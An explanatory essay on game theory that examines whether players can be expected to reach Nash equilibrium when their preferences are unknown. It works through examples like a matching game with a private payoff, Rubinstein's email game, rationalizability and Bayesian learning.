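# Is it justified to assume that players reach equilibrium when their preferences are unknown?

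## Knowing the rules of a game without knowing what the players want

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It took shape with a 1944 book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and economists now use it to analyse auctions, wage bargaining and price wars. They usually predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), a Princeton doctoral thesis, defined the idea for any number of players and proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

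Working out an equilibrium requires knowing what the players want, and often nobody knows all of it. In a sealed-bid auction for a painting, anyone can read the rules, but each bidder keeps private how much the painting is worth to them. Game theorists still predict equilibrium in such cases, but they disagree about whether the players' reasoning, their long experience of play, or something else justifies the prediction.

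### The protocol and the game

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls the part of a game that everyone can see the game protocol. It specifies who moves when, what they know at that point, which moves they can make, and what material outcome, usually money, follows each way of playing. A game consists of a protocol and a payoff function for each player, which represents what that player wants.

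In one of Weibull's examples, a proposer offers a responder either half of a sum of money or a tenth of it. The responder has to take the half but may refuse the tenth, in which case both get nothing. Play can end in three ways, and each person can rank these in six ways without ties, so the protocol is compatible with 36 different games. A responder who cares only about money will take the tenth, but one who resents a low offer may prefer that both get nothing, so it would help the proposer to know which kind of responder he faces. Preferences also need not depend only on the final sums. Weibull cites experiments in which people's readiness to refuse an offer varied with what else the proposer could have offered.

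A payoff function assigns a number to every outcome so that the player always prefers the prospect, including any gamble, with the higher expected value. As Nash pointed out, one can multiply a player's payoffs by a positive constant and add another constant, and the game is essentially the same, with the same equilibria. Because the units are arbitrary, it makes no sense to compare one player's payoffs with another's.

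A pure strategy is a complete plan of what to do. A mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities, as when someone tosses a coin to decide. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies each of which is a best response to the rest. In symbols, a set of strategies s is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy t that i could adopt,

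pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; t),

where pᵢ is player i's expected payoff and (s; t) means s with i's own strategy replaced by t. One consequence does most of the work in what follows. A player who randomises between two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, since otherwise it would pay to drop the worse one.

### A matching game with one private number

Two players, A and B, each put down a coin, Heads or Tails up, without seeing the other's. A wants the coins to match and B wants them to differ. A gets a from two Heads, 1 from two Tails and 0 from a mismatch, where a is a positive number that only A knows. B gets 1 from any mismatch and 0 from any match. The table lists A's payoff first.

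| | B shows Heads | B shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows Heads | a, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A shows Tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell one of the two would rather have shown the other side. So both must randomise, and each must be indifferent between Heads and Tails. Let q be the probability that B shows Heads. Heads then gives A an expected payoff of aq, and Tails gives 1 − q. The two are equal when

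q = 1/(1 + a).

Let p be the probability that A shows Heads. B expects 1 − p from Heads and p from Tails, so p = 1/2.

With a = 1, the game is ordinary matching pennies, and both players show Heads half the time in equilibrium. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the same equilibrium, using payoffs of 1 and −1 (the payoffs here, doubled and lowered by one). With a = 3, A still shows Heads half the time, but B does so only a quarter of the time.

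A has come to value a match on Heads three times as much, yet B is the one who behaves differently, which looks backwards. This happens because each player's probabilities have to leave the other indifferent, so they depend on the other's payoffs. B has no reason based on its own payoffs to choose 1/4, since B expects exactly 1/2 from any strategy as long as A shows Heads half the time. The figure of 1/4 matters only because a larger share of Heads would give A a reason to show Heads every time, and a smaller share would give A a reason to show Tails every time.

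Suppose B guesses that a is 1 and tosses a fair coin, when in fact a is 3. A's expected payoff is then 1.5 from Heads and 0.5 from Tails, so A shows Heads every time. The two are out of equilibrium because B's best response to that is Tails every time.

Knowing the stakes in money would not be enough to determine the equilibrium. The value a = 3 means that A is indifferent between a sure match on Tails and a one-in-three chance of a match on Heads, with a mismatch otherwise. Suppose the protocol pays A three dollars for two Heads, one dollar for two Tails and nothing for a mismatch. If A values money in proportion to the amount, a is 3 and B's equilibrium probability of Heads is 0.25. If A's payoff instead grows with the square root of the amount, as it might for someone who dislikes risk, the same payments make a about 1.73 and B's probability about 0.37.

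When the same players meet again and again, game theorists call what happens in one period the stage game and the whole sequence the repeated game. A strategy in the repeated game can depend on everything that has happened so far. B can therefore watch A and try to infer a, but A has a motive to prevent it. In the stage-game equilibrium with a = 3, A earns 3/4 per period. If B believes that a is 1 and keeps tossing a fair coin, A can toss a fair coin too and earn 1 per period, while looking exactly like a player for whom a really is 1. (Showing Heads every time would earn 1.5, but B would soon notice.)

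### Players who do not know and analysts who do not know

If B does not know a, it is unclear why the players would reach equilibrium, because equilibrium requires B to choose one particular probability and a determines that probability.

If B is instead A's sister and has known A's tastes for thirty years, the two may reach equilibrium without trouble. But an economist who watches them without knowing A's tastes cannot calculate the equilibrium in advance or recognise it afterwards. For example, if B shows Heads 37 per cent of the time, this fits equilibrium if a is 1.73 but not if a is 3.

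Much of the literature deals either with players who don't know each other's preferences or with observers who don't know the players' preferences, but not both. Theorists who study learning specify everyone's payoffs themselves, then ask how players who can't see each other's payoffs would come to behave. Their theorems may show that players will reach equilibrium, but an observer who doesn't know the payoffs still can't tell where that equilibrium is. Experimenters face the observer's problem because they set subjects' payments, not their preferences. Weibull distinguished a game's rules from its players' preferences to argue that many reported violations of equilibrium may only reflect wrong guesses about what the subjects wanted.

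### Nash's two readings of equilibrium

Near the end of his thesis, Nash gave two accounts of why anyone should expect an equilibrium, and they differ in what the players have to know. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a seminar held for his Nobel Prize, note that Nash did not include either account in his other publications, and that the second remained largely unknown until shortly before the seminar.

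In the first account, the players meet once and reason. Nash asked what a "rational" prediction of their behaviour would require. It should be unique, the players should be able to deduce and use it, and knowing it should not give any player a reason to act against it. The last requirement leads to equilibrium, because any other prediction would give at least one player a reason to deviate if the players believed it. In the seminar, the economist Eric van Damme called a theory of rational behaviour that prescribed anything else self-destroying. Nash acknowledged that the players must know the full structure of the game, and he called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

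Many games have more than one equilibrium, which is a serious problem, but the matching game has exactly one for each value of a. It instead fails the requirement that the players can deduce the prediction, because B cannot work out 1/4 without knowing a. Modern versions of this account assume the missing knowledge, either as common knowledge of the payoffs or as a shared probability distribution over the "types" that A might be.

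Nash called the second account the "mass-action" interpretation. Each role has a whole population, say a thousand A's and a thousand B's, and each round matches a randomly drawn A with a randomly drawn B. The players don't need to know the structure of the game or reason well. They only learn from experience how well each of their own pure strategies does. Nash assumed that the share of each population using each strategy is stable. The A's then learn what Heads and Tails earn against the B's as they actually behave, and use only what earns most. The B's do likewise. Every strategy in use is thus a best response to the frequencies in the other population, which is the condition for an equilibrium. The probabilities in a mixed strategy are now the shares of a population using each pure strategy. With a = 3, a quarter of the B's show Heads, possibly the same people every time, and no individual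 has to randomize.

On this account the B's don't need to know a. If half of them show Heads while a is 3, the A's earn 1.5 from Heads and 0.5 from Tails, so they drift towards Heads. The B's who show Heads then begin to lose and drift towards Tails. The A's preferences affect the B's only through what the A's do. Weibull made this precise in his contribution to the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded. He defined a class of adjustment rules under which any population at rest is in Nash equilibrium, and he observed that people following such rules don't need to know the payoffs in other roles, or even their own in detail. It is enough that people tend, on average, to move towards some of the strategies that are doing better than average.

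The argument then depends on the population settling into stable frequencies, which Nash assumed but did not derive. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011), in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*, remark that he was not very explicit about any process that would lead to equilibrium. In the matching game, the frequencies have no obvious reason to stop at equilibrium. Once fewer than a quarter of the B's show Heads, Tails becomes the better choice for the A's. Once most of the A's have switched to Tails, the B's do better with Heads, and when enough of them have returned to it, the A's follow. The frequencies circle the equilibrium, and whether they converge to it depends on exactly how people adjust.

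Even a population whose behavior has stopped changing may not be in equilibrium. Weibull also considered people who only copy strategies that others in their role already use. If every A and every B shows Tails, the B's lose every round, but no B shows Heads for the others to copy, so nothing changes. Weibull showed that a resting point of such a population is an equilibrium if every strategy is present at the start and the process converges to that point, or if the point survives small disturbances.

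The usual mass-action model, as Weibull describes it, also assumes that everyone in the same role has identical preferences. If instead half of the A's have a = 1 and the other half have a = 3, the prediction becomes much less precise. The first half can show Tails and the second half Heads, which leaves the B's indifferent, and then any share of Heads among the B's from a quarter to a half is an equilibrium. So hidden preferences that vary from person to person can leave the B's behaviour undetermined even when everyone has adjusted perfectly.

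Nash thought that the populations need not be large, but Bernergård and Wärneryd found an exception when both players come from a single pool. Suppose two people drawn from a pool of ten each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two options, and the pool is split five and five. Each person has four potential partners who choose the same option and five who choose the other, so each would gain by switching, even though the even split is an equilibrium of the underlying game. This cannot happen when each role has a separate population, as Nash described, because nobody's own choice changes the mix of choices they face.

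Nash wrote that "we can only expect some sort of approximate equilibrium", because people's information, their use of it and the stability of the frequencies would all be imperfect. Later theorists speak of an ε-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own strategy.

Specialists have judged the second account, mass action, differently. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, a survey of evolutionary game theory, concluded with qualifications that people do eventually play an equilibrium in a range of settings. Hart (2012), in *Game Dynamics and Equilibria*, wrote that how players reach equilibrium in long-term interaction was still not well settled. Mass action frees B from having to know a by assuming that behaviour has already become stable, whereas in the matching game knowing a would have let B work out where to stop.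 The remaining question is whether experience makes that knowledge unnecessary, or whether assumptions about how people adjust, and whether they ever settle, have only taken its place.

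## The view that rational players can reason their way to equilibrium

In Nash's first account, the players deduce the equilibrium before anyone moves, which he conceded would require them to know the whole game. In the 1980s, researchers in a branch of the subject called epistemic game theory began to examine in detail what players must know or believe about each other for their choices to form an equilibrium. The best-known answer requires less of players than most theorists had expected, and one part of it requires no knowledge of anyone else's preferences.

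### What the players have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call a player rational if the player's action maximises expected payoff given the player's beliefs. They count a player as knowing a fact if the player gives it probability 1. Their preliminary observation is that if every player is rational, knows their own payoff function, and knows which strategies the others have chosen, then the chosen strategies are a Nash equilibrium. This follows because a rational player who knows what the others are doing picks a best response to it.

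The players in this argument do not know each other's preferences, and they need not even think each other rational. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each earn 2 if both choose a first option, 1 if both choose a second, and nothing if they differ. Each is certain that the other will choose the second option, so each chooses it too, and they are in equilibrium. Yet Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is choosing the second option when his own beliefs favour the first.

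In the matching game, suppose a is 3, A knows that B shows Heads a quarter of the time, and B knows that A shows Heads half the time. Neither can gain by changing strategy, even if B doesn't know a. So if players can come to know each other's strategies, unknown preferences don't prevent equilibrium.

But the players still need some way to know each other's choices. They put down their coins at the same moment, so B cannot see A's choice first. B could try to deduce it from A's preferences, but that requires knowing a, which the preliminary observation was supposed to make unnecessary. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), held that other people's utilities matter to a player only as information for predicting what those people will do. A player who can already predict the others' choices can therefore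 ignore their preferences, but without that prediction has little else to reason from. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, remark that the information in the preliminary observation is enough for being in equilibrium, but that reaching equilibrium from somewhere else is more demanding.

Aumann and Brandenburger's main theorems therefore replace knowledge of the others' actions with knowledge of their conjectures, meaning the probabilities each player gives to the others' actions. On this reading, players choose for reasons of their own rather than by tossing a coin, and the figure of 1/4 describes A's uncertainty about whether B will show Heads or Tails. For two players, the theorem is that if both know both payoff functions, both know that both are rational, and each knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

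The proof is easy to follow in the matching game. Suppose B thinks that A may show either side. B knows that A is rational, so each side must be a best response to what A expects of B. B knows what A expects, a probability q of Heads, and B knows a. Heads and Tails can both be best responses only if q has its equilibrium value, 1/(1 + a). The same reasoning about B gives p = 1/2. (B cannot be sure that A will show Heads. A would know this, would therefore expect Tails from B, and would show Tails.)

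With two players, this reasoning needs only mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact in question. Common knowledge is far stronger, because it also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Many theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger by their own account, had written that equilibrium presupposes common knowledge of the game or of the strategies.

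That level has to include the payoffs, however. Suppose that a is either 3 or 1/3 with equal probability, and that both players know this but only A knows which value it is. If A expects B to show Heads half the time, A shows Heads when a is 3 and Tails when a is 1/3. B therefore expects Heads and Tails with equal probability, is indifferent, and may show either, which is consistent with A's expectation. Both players are rational, and their rationality and conjectures can be common knowledge. But the conjectures are not an equilibrium for either value of a, because equilibrium requires B to show Heads with probability 1/4 if a is 3 and 3/4 if a is 1/3. The only missing condition is B's knowledge of a. Aumann and Brandenburger state that their theorems require more than each player knowing their own payoff function.

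With three or more players, two players may hold different conjectures about a third, and then no single conjecture could be the third player's part in an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for this case still assumes mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality. It also assumes that the players' conjectures are common knowledge and that the players have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs.

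Both additions are necessary, as an example with a third player, Matt, illustrates. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. Aumann and Brandenburger construct beliefs under which everybody thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but Matt thinks the two coins will match with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players know each other's conjectures and share a prior, and their rationality is common knowledge. They are out of equilibrium because their conjectures are not common knowledge.

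Barelli, Hellman, and Bach and Tsakas later reached the same conclusions from somewhat weaker common-knowledge assumptions, according to the literature review in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023). Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, tried to drop the common prior, arguing that nobody knows how players would arrive at one before they play. He assumed instead that players know their beliefs will prove correct. He found that this assumption is consistent with mutual knowledge of rationality in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but can contradict it when there are more than two players.

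### What is left without knowledge of each other's beliefs

It is odd for a player to know another person's conjecture. A natural test of reasoning alone is to remove that knowledge and keep everything else, with payoffs and rationality as common knowledge. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out the consequences. In Bernheim's example, Row picks a row of the table and Column picks a column, and Row's payoff is listed first.

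| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| R2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| R3 | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| R4 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

Players can rule out some strategies by reasoning. Whatever Row does, Column does better by tossing a coin between C1 and C3 than by playing C4, so a rational Column never plays C4. Row has reason to play R4 only if Column might play C4. Since Row knows Column's payoffs and knows that Column is rational, Row can rule out C4 and therefore won't play R4. Row could not rule out C4 without knowing Column's preferences.

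Three strategies remain for each player, and the only Nash equilibrium is R2 with C2. But Row can defend R1 by expecting C3. Column would play C3 if Column expected R3, Row would play R3 if Row expected C1, and Column would play C1 if Column expected R1, the strategy Row set out to defend. The players act rationally at every step, and further beliefs about beliefs can repeat the same circle, so nothing Row knows contradicts this reasoning. Bernheim and Pearce call a strategy rationalizable if a player can justify it in this way. Every strategy in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, but as Pearce stressed, players who each choose a rationalizable strategy need not end up in equilibrium. Row and Column may even hope not to, because, as Bernheim pointed out, if they stick to their first and third strategies and outguess each other equally often, each expects 3.5, compared with 3 in equilibrium.

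The matching game counts more strongly against the view. Even when a is common knowledge, so that B knows it exactly, reasoning eliminates no choices. A may show Heads expecting B to show Heads, B may show Heads expecting A to show Tails, A may show Tails expecting B to show Tails, and B may show Tails expecting A to show Heads. Bernheim concluded that equilibrium comes from restrictions on players' expectations, which rationality does not imply and which may be plausible in one game but not in another.

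A recent result partly supports this view. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, consider which actions are "plausible" in a game and in every smaller game obtained by deleting actions. First, they require all of a player's plausible actions to be best responses to the same belief about the opponent, whereas rationalizability allows a different belief for each action. Second, plausible actions must remain plausible when the players discard implausible ones. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, these conditions select exactly the actions played with positive probability in the unique equilibrium.

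In Bernheim's circle, requiring a single belief prevents R1 and R3 from both being plausible, because any belief about Column that makes them equally good makes R2 better than both. The result is weaker outside zero-sum games. In the game that pays both players 2 for one way of coordinating and 1 for the other, three answers meet the conditions, and Brandl and Brandt construct a game in which no answer does. Their conditions determine which actions the players use, but not the probabilities. In the matching game, for any positive a, both sides of the coin are plausible for both players. The result therefore still holds when B doesn't know a, but only because it doesn't specify the probability of 1/4.

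### Turning unknown preferences into known odds

These arguments assume that the payoffs are known, which John Harsanyi considered a major defect of game theory. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), he suggested why nobody had fixed it. Suppose two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on. A theory that tracked the whole sequence of beliefs would be unmanageable.

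Harsanyi replaced the sequence with a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each player. A type contains everything private to the player, including their payoff function and their information about the others. Each player sees only their own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery, much as card players see only their own hands but know what is in the deck. Game theorists can then apply Nash's definition to this larger game. In the resulting Bayesian equilibrium, each type of each player chooses a best response, given the odds of meeting the various types of the others.

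The matching game with a equal to 3 or 1/3 is a game of this kind, and B's even split is one of its many Bayesian equilibria. If B shows Heads with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, A shows Heads when a is 3 and Tails when a is 1/3, and B has no reason to change. So the method justifies an equilibrium prediction for the larger game, but it does not bring B to 1/4, the equilibrium probability for the actual payoffs when a is 3.

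The answer also depends heavily on the probability of each value of a. B must show Heads a quarter of the time if a is 3 with probability 9/10, but three quarters of the time if that probability is 1/10. Suppose A believes the probability is 9/10 and thinks this is obvious to everyone, while B is just as sure that it is 1/10. Each correctly calculates a Bayesian equilibrium from their own beliefs, but their strategies together are not an equilibrium. B no longer has to know a, but both players must know the probability of each value of a, and know that the other is using the same probabilities.

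Types by themselves assume little about the players. Aumann and Brandenburger explain that practically any coherent set of beliefs about beliefs can be encoded as a type, and they treat the type framework as a language for describing players. The common prior is the restrictive assumption. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi distinguished consistent games, in which the players' beliefs all derive from one basic distribution, from inconsistent games, in which no such distribution exists. He favoured assuming consistency unless there were special reasons against it.

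How reasonable that is depends on the case. An insurer with decades of claims data may well know how risks are distributed among its customers, and the customers may know that it knows. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, accept Harsanyi's method for situations like this, where there really is an earlier stage with odds that everyone knows, but they think many situations have no such stage. The players just have beliefs, and the theorist invents the lottery. In that case, the model requires assumptions about beliefs that the theorist cannot check.

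### What a small doubt about payoffs does

Some predictions that assume players are certain of each other's payoffs are still nearly right when players are only almost sure of them, but others fail.

Theorists often simplify a game by deleting weakly dominated strategies, those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and then repeating this in the smaller game. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, showed that this procedure relies on players having no doubts about their opponents' payoffs. If players have doubts, rationality justifies one round of such deletions, and after it only the deletion of strategies that do worse than some alternative in every remaining case. In later rounds, a weakly dominated strategy may tie with its alternative in some cases, and a small chance that an opponent has unusual tastes and will use a deleted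 strategy can break the tie in its favour. If that chance is small enough, it cannot make up for a clear loss in every remaining case.

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 is the most famous example of a small doubt having large effects. Weinstein and Yildiz work through a numerical version in which two players each decide whether to attack, and their payoffs depend on a number θ. Both players face the same payoffs, so the table shows them for only one player.

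| A player's own choice | If the other attacks | If the other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | θ | θ − 1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

A player should attack if the probability that the other attacks is above 1 − θ. If it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, that threshold is 0.6, and it is an equilibrium for both players to attack and also an equilibrium for both to stay out.

Now let θ be 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability, and let only player 1 see which. When it is −0.4, attacking is a mistake whatever the other player does. When it is 0.4, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, and the computers confirm every message they receive until one gets lost. Each message gets lost with probability one half. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and received, and decides whether to attack.

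If player 2 has received no message, either θ is −0.4, which had probability 1/2, or θ is 0.4 and the first message got lost, which had probability 1/4. Player 2 therefore thinks it two-thirds likely that θ is −0.4 and player 1 is staying out, so player 2 stays out too. If player 1 knows that θ is 0.4 and has sent a message but received no confirmation, either the message got lost, which had probability 1/4, or the confirmation did, which had probability 1/8. The odds are again two to one that player 2 received nothing and is staying out. The chance that player 2 attacks is at most 1/3, well below 0.6, so player 1 stays out. If player 2 has received one message but no answer to the confirmation, the odds are two to one that player 1 is in the position just described, so player 2 stays out as well. The same argument applies after any number of messages. Two players whose computers have exchanged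 forty messages both stay out, even though they know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for about forty levels.

The argument still works when messages are lost less often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out a version in which each message fails with a small probability ε. This strengthens the first step, because a player who receives nothing compares a probability of 0.51 that no message was sent with a probability of 0.49ε that one was sent and lost.

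Weinstein and Yildiz then change only the alternative to 0.4, making it 1.2, a value at which attacking is best whatever the other player does. A player 2 who has received no message thinks it two-thirds likely that player 1 is attacking, and so attacks. A player 1 who has received no confirmation thinks an attack by player 2 equally likely, and since two-thirds is above 0.6, attacks too. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so everyone attacks. Players in the two versions can have the same beliefs about the payoffs, and about what the other knows, to any finite depth, but still act differently because the remote alternative at the bottom of the chain is different.

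Their general theorem extends this to every finite game. If there are finitely many types and an action is rationalizable for one of them, then there are other types, with beliefs arbitrarily close to that type's up to any chosen level, for whom it is the only rationalizable action. It remains the only one after small further changes in their beliefs. So a prediction survives small errors about the players' beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy. Assuming equilibrium, or some refinement of it, adds no robust predictions to those rationalizability already gives. Where only one outcome is rationalizable, slight doubts about beliefs don't change the prediction. But in the matching game every action is rationalizable even when a is common knowledge, so the equilibrium prediction isn't robust, even though the game has only one equilibrium.

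How much this should worry someone who believes in the reasoning account depends partly on the theorem's assumptions and on what counts as a small doubt. The theorem assumes that for each action there are conceivable payoffs that make it the best choice whatever the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this drops all common knowledge about payoffs, which is a needlessly severe test in many settings. In an auction, for example, it is hard to imagine a bidder who would rather pay more for the same painting. The disagreement about small doubts concerns how likely θ = 0.4 must be at the start. In both versions of the mail game it had only an even chance, but Kajii and Morris require a nearby model to make it very likely. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that, by this standard, one can construct a nearby model in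 which everyone stays out but none in which everyone attacks. They reply that the standard makes sense only when the situation really had a starting point.

Some theorists have seen small doubts as helpful. Carlsson and van Damme let each player observe θ with a slight error and found that, under mild conditions, the only rationalizable action was to attack if the observed value was above 1/2 and stay out if it was below. They took this as a reason to select one equilibrium over the other. Morris and Shin then added a public signal about θ, and varying that signal can produce either outcome. Repeating the game does not remove the problem either. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that small changes in beliefs can make any feasible payoffs the only rationalizable ones, provided each player gets at least what they could secure alone. This holds even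 when the players believe that the payoff structure and the weight they give to future payoffs are common knowledge.

### Help from outside the game

If players cannot form matching expectations by reasoning from payoffs, they may still form them by looking for the option that stands out, now called a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that people often coordinate this way. Bernheim discusses Schelling's case of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged where. Two natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, so each pair generally succeeds. But when a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, the native has no obvious place to go.

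This rationale can still work when preferences are unknown, provided that very little about them matters. The two people in New York need to know little more than that both want to meet. The rationale doesn't help in the matching game, because the probability that stands out is one half, which is B's equilibrium probability only if a happens to be 1. B also cannot conform to an equilibrium without being able to work it out, so it would not help if Nash equilibrium itself were focal because everyone usually plays it, a possibility Bernheim considers.

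Agreements look more promising. Suppose the players can talk beforehand but can't make binding commitments. Only an equilibrium gives nobody a reason to break the agreement, as with Nash's rational prediction. The players seem able to keep their preferences private here. Someone proposes a strategy for each player, and each player silently checks whether their own part is a best response to the rest, then says yes or no. If everyone truthfully says yes, the proposal is an equilibrium, by the same reasoning as in Aumann and Brandenburger's preliminary observation.

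The weak point is the assumption that players answer truthfully. Suppose a is 3 and B proposes that both players toss fair coins. An honest A would say no, since A would rather show Heads every time. But A does better by saying yes. As in the repeated game, A earns more by passing for someone with a = 1 than in the true equilibrium, even while keeping the agreement. In a single round, A could earn still more by breaking it. Where the players mostly want the same thing, as in New York, they have little reason to lie, and talking can bring them to equilibrium. Bernheim adds that the talking is presumably itself a game, so assuming that it ends in agreement may beg the question.

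If a trusted adviser tells each player what to do, the same difficulty passes to the adviser. Each player needs only their own payoff function to decide whether to obey, assuming that the others obey. But the adviser needs to know everyone's payoffs to find recommendations that all the players will want to follow, and the obvious way to learn those payoffs is to ask the players.

Custom lets players coordinate without announcing anything. Drivers keep to the right because they know that others do, without asking why. Aumann and Brandenburger offer a similar example of how someone could know another person's conjecture, though they say they don't want to make too much of it. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what they are, so she knows what he expects of her. Her knowledge comes from a record of earlier sales, and neither of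 them had to deduce it from the other's preferences.

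## The view that repeated play teaches rational players to predict each other

Two players who meet repeatedly build up a record of play, much like the record of earlier bargains that the car buyer used to work out what the salesman expected of her. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer 1993) proves that, under one assumption, players who maximise expected payoff and update their beliefs based on what they see will eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, even if they never learn each other's preferences. The assumption concerns the beliefs the players start with, and most of the argument since has been about whether to accept it.

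### Beliefs about strategies instead of payoffs

Kalai and Lehrer consider a stage game that the same players repeat forever. After each period, everyone sees what everyone did. Each player knows their own payoff function and maximises a discounted sum of payoffs, in which each period counts for a fixed fraction, the discount factor, of the one before. A player with a discount factor near 0 cares almost only about the present, and one with a discount factor near 1 is patient.

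Players don't know each other's payoff functions. Each player starts with beliefs about the strategies the others will follow in the repeated game. A strategy is a complete plan, such as "show Heads half the time whatever happens" or "copy A's last move". A player may spread belief over thousands of these plans, but these beliefs affect the choice of action only through the forecast they jointly imply of how opponents will behave after each possible history.

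Stalnaker held that other people's utilities are useful only for prediction. If so, a player can leave them out and predict opponents' actions directly, as Kalai and Lehrer's players do. These players don't even assume that their opponents act optimally, so knowing an opponent's payoffs would not help them, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

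The players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the matching game, suppose A gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that B shows Heads half the time and 0.1 to the hypothesis that B shows Heads a quarter of the time. The odds on a quarter start at 1 to 9. Every time B shows Heads, A halves those odds, because Heads is half as likely under that hypothesis. Every time B shows Tails, A multiplies them by 1.5. After 5 Heads in 20 plays, the odds are

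(1/9) × 0.5⁵ × 1.5¹⁵ ≈ 1.52,

which is a probability of about 0.60. After 10 Heads in 40 plays, it is about 0.95. A's forecast that B will show Heads next falls from 0.475 at the start to 0.35 and then to 0.26. If B had instead shown 10 Heads in the first 20 plays, the probability of the second hypothesis would have dropped below 0.01.

### When forecasts must become accurate

A's forecasts improve in this example because one of A's two hypotheses is true. Kalai and Lehrer's assumption generalises this. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents actually use. A weaker condition, called absolute continuity, is enough for the theorem. It requires each player's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies. These events include facts about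 the whole infinite course of play, such as "B shows Heads a quarter of the time in the long run".

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity makes opinions merge. Let Q be the true probability distribution over infinite courses of play, P the distribution a player believes in, and h the history so far. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between P(E | h) and Q(E | h) over all future events E shrinks to zero as the history grows.

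Suppose a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive prior probability w to the opponents' true strategies. The beliefs then give every history at least w times its true probability, so the ratio of the true probability to the believed one can never exceed 1/w. But whenever the player's forecast is wrong, the ratio tends to rise, because what happens is on average likelier under the truth than under the forecast. The bound on the ratio therefore limits the total forecast error. With two actions, the squared forecast errors over the infinite game add up, in expectation, to at most half the natural logarithm of 1/w. If w is 0.1, as in A's case, that is about 1.15, so A can expect to be wrong by ten percentage points or more in at most 115 periods. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the general proof, which shows that the same ratio converges to a positive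 limit. Once it has settled, further play can no longer distinguish the player's beliefs from the truth.

The example also shows how easily the condition can fail. Suppose a is 3. Heads is then A's better choice whenever A's forecast is above a quarter, and it always is, because A never completely rules out the hypothesis that B shows Heads half the time. So A shows Heads every time. A rational B who notices this will stop showing Heads a quarter of the time and always show Tails. After a long enough run of Tails, A is nearly certain that B shows Heads a quarter of the time, which is the closest A's beliefs can come to the truth. A keeps showing Heads and loses every round, despite updating and maximising correctly throughout. The condition fails because A's beliefs gave probability zero to the endless run of Tails that B's strategy produced, even though they gave every finite run a positive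 probability.

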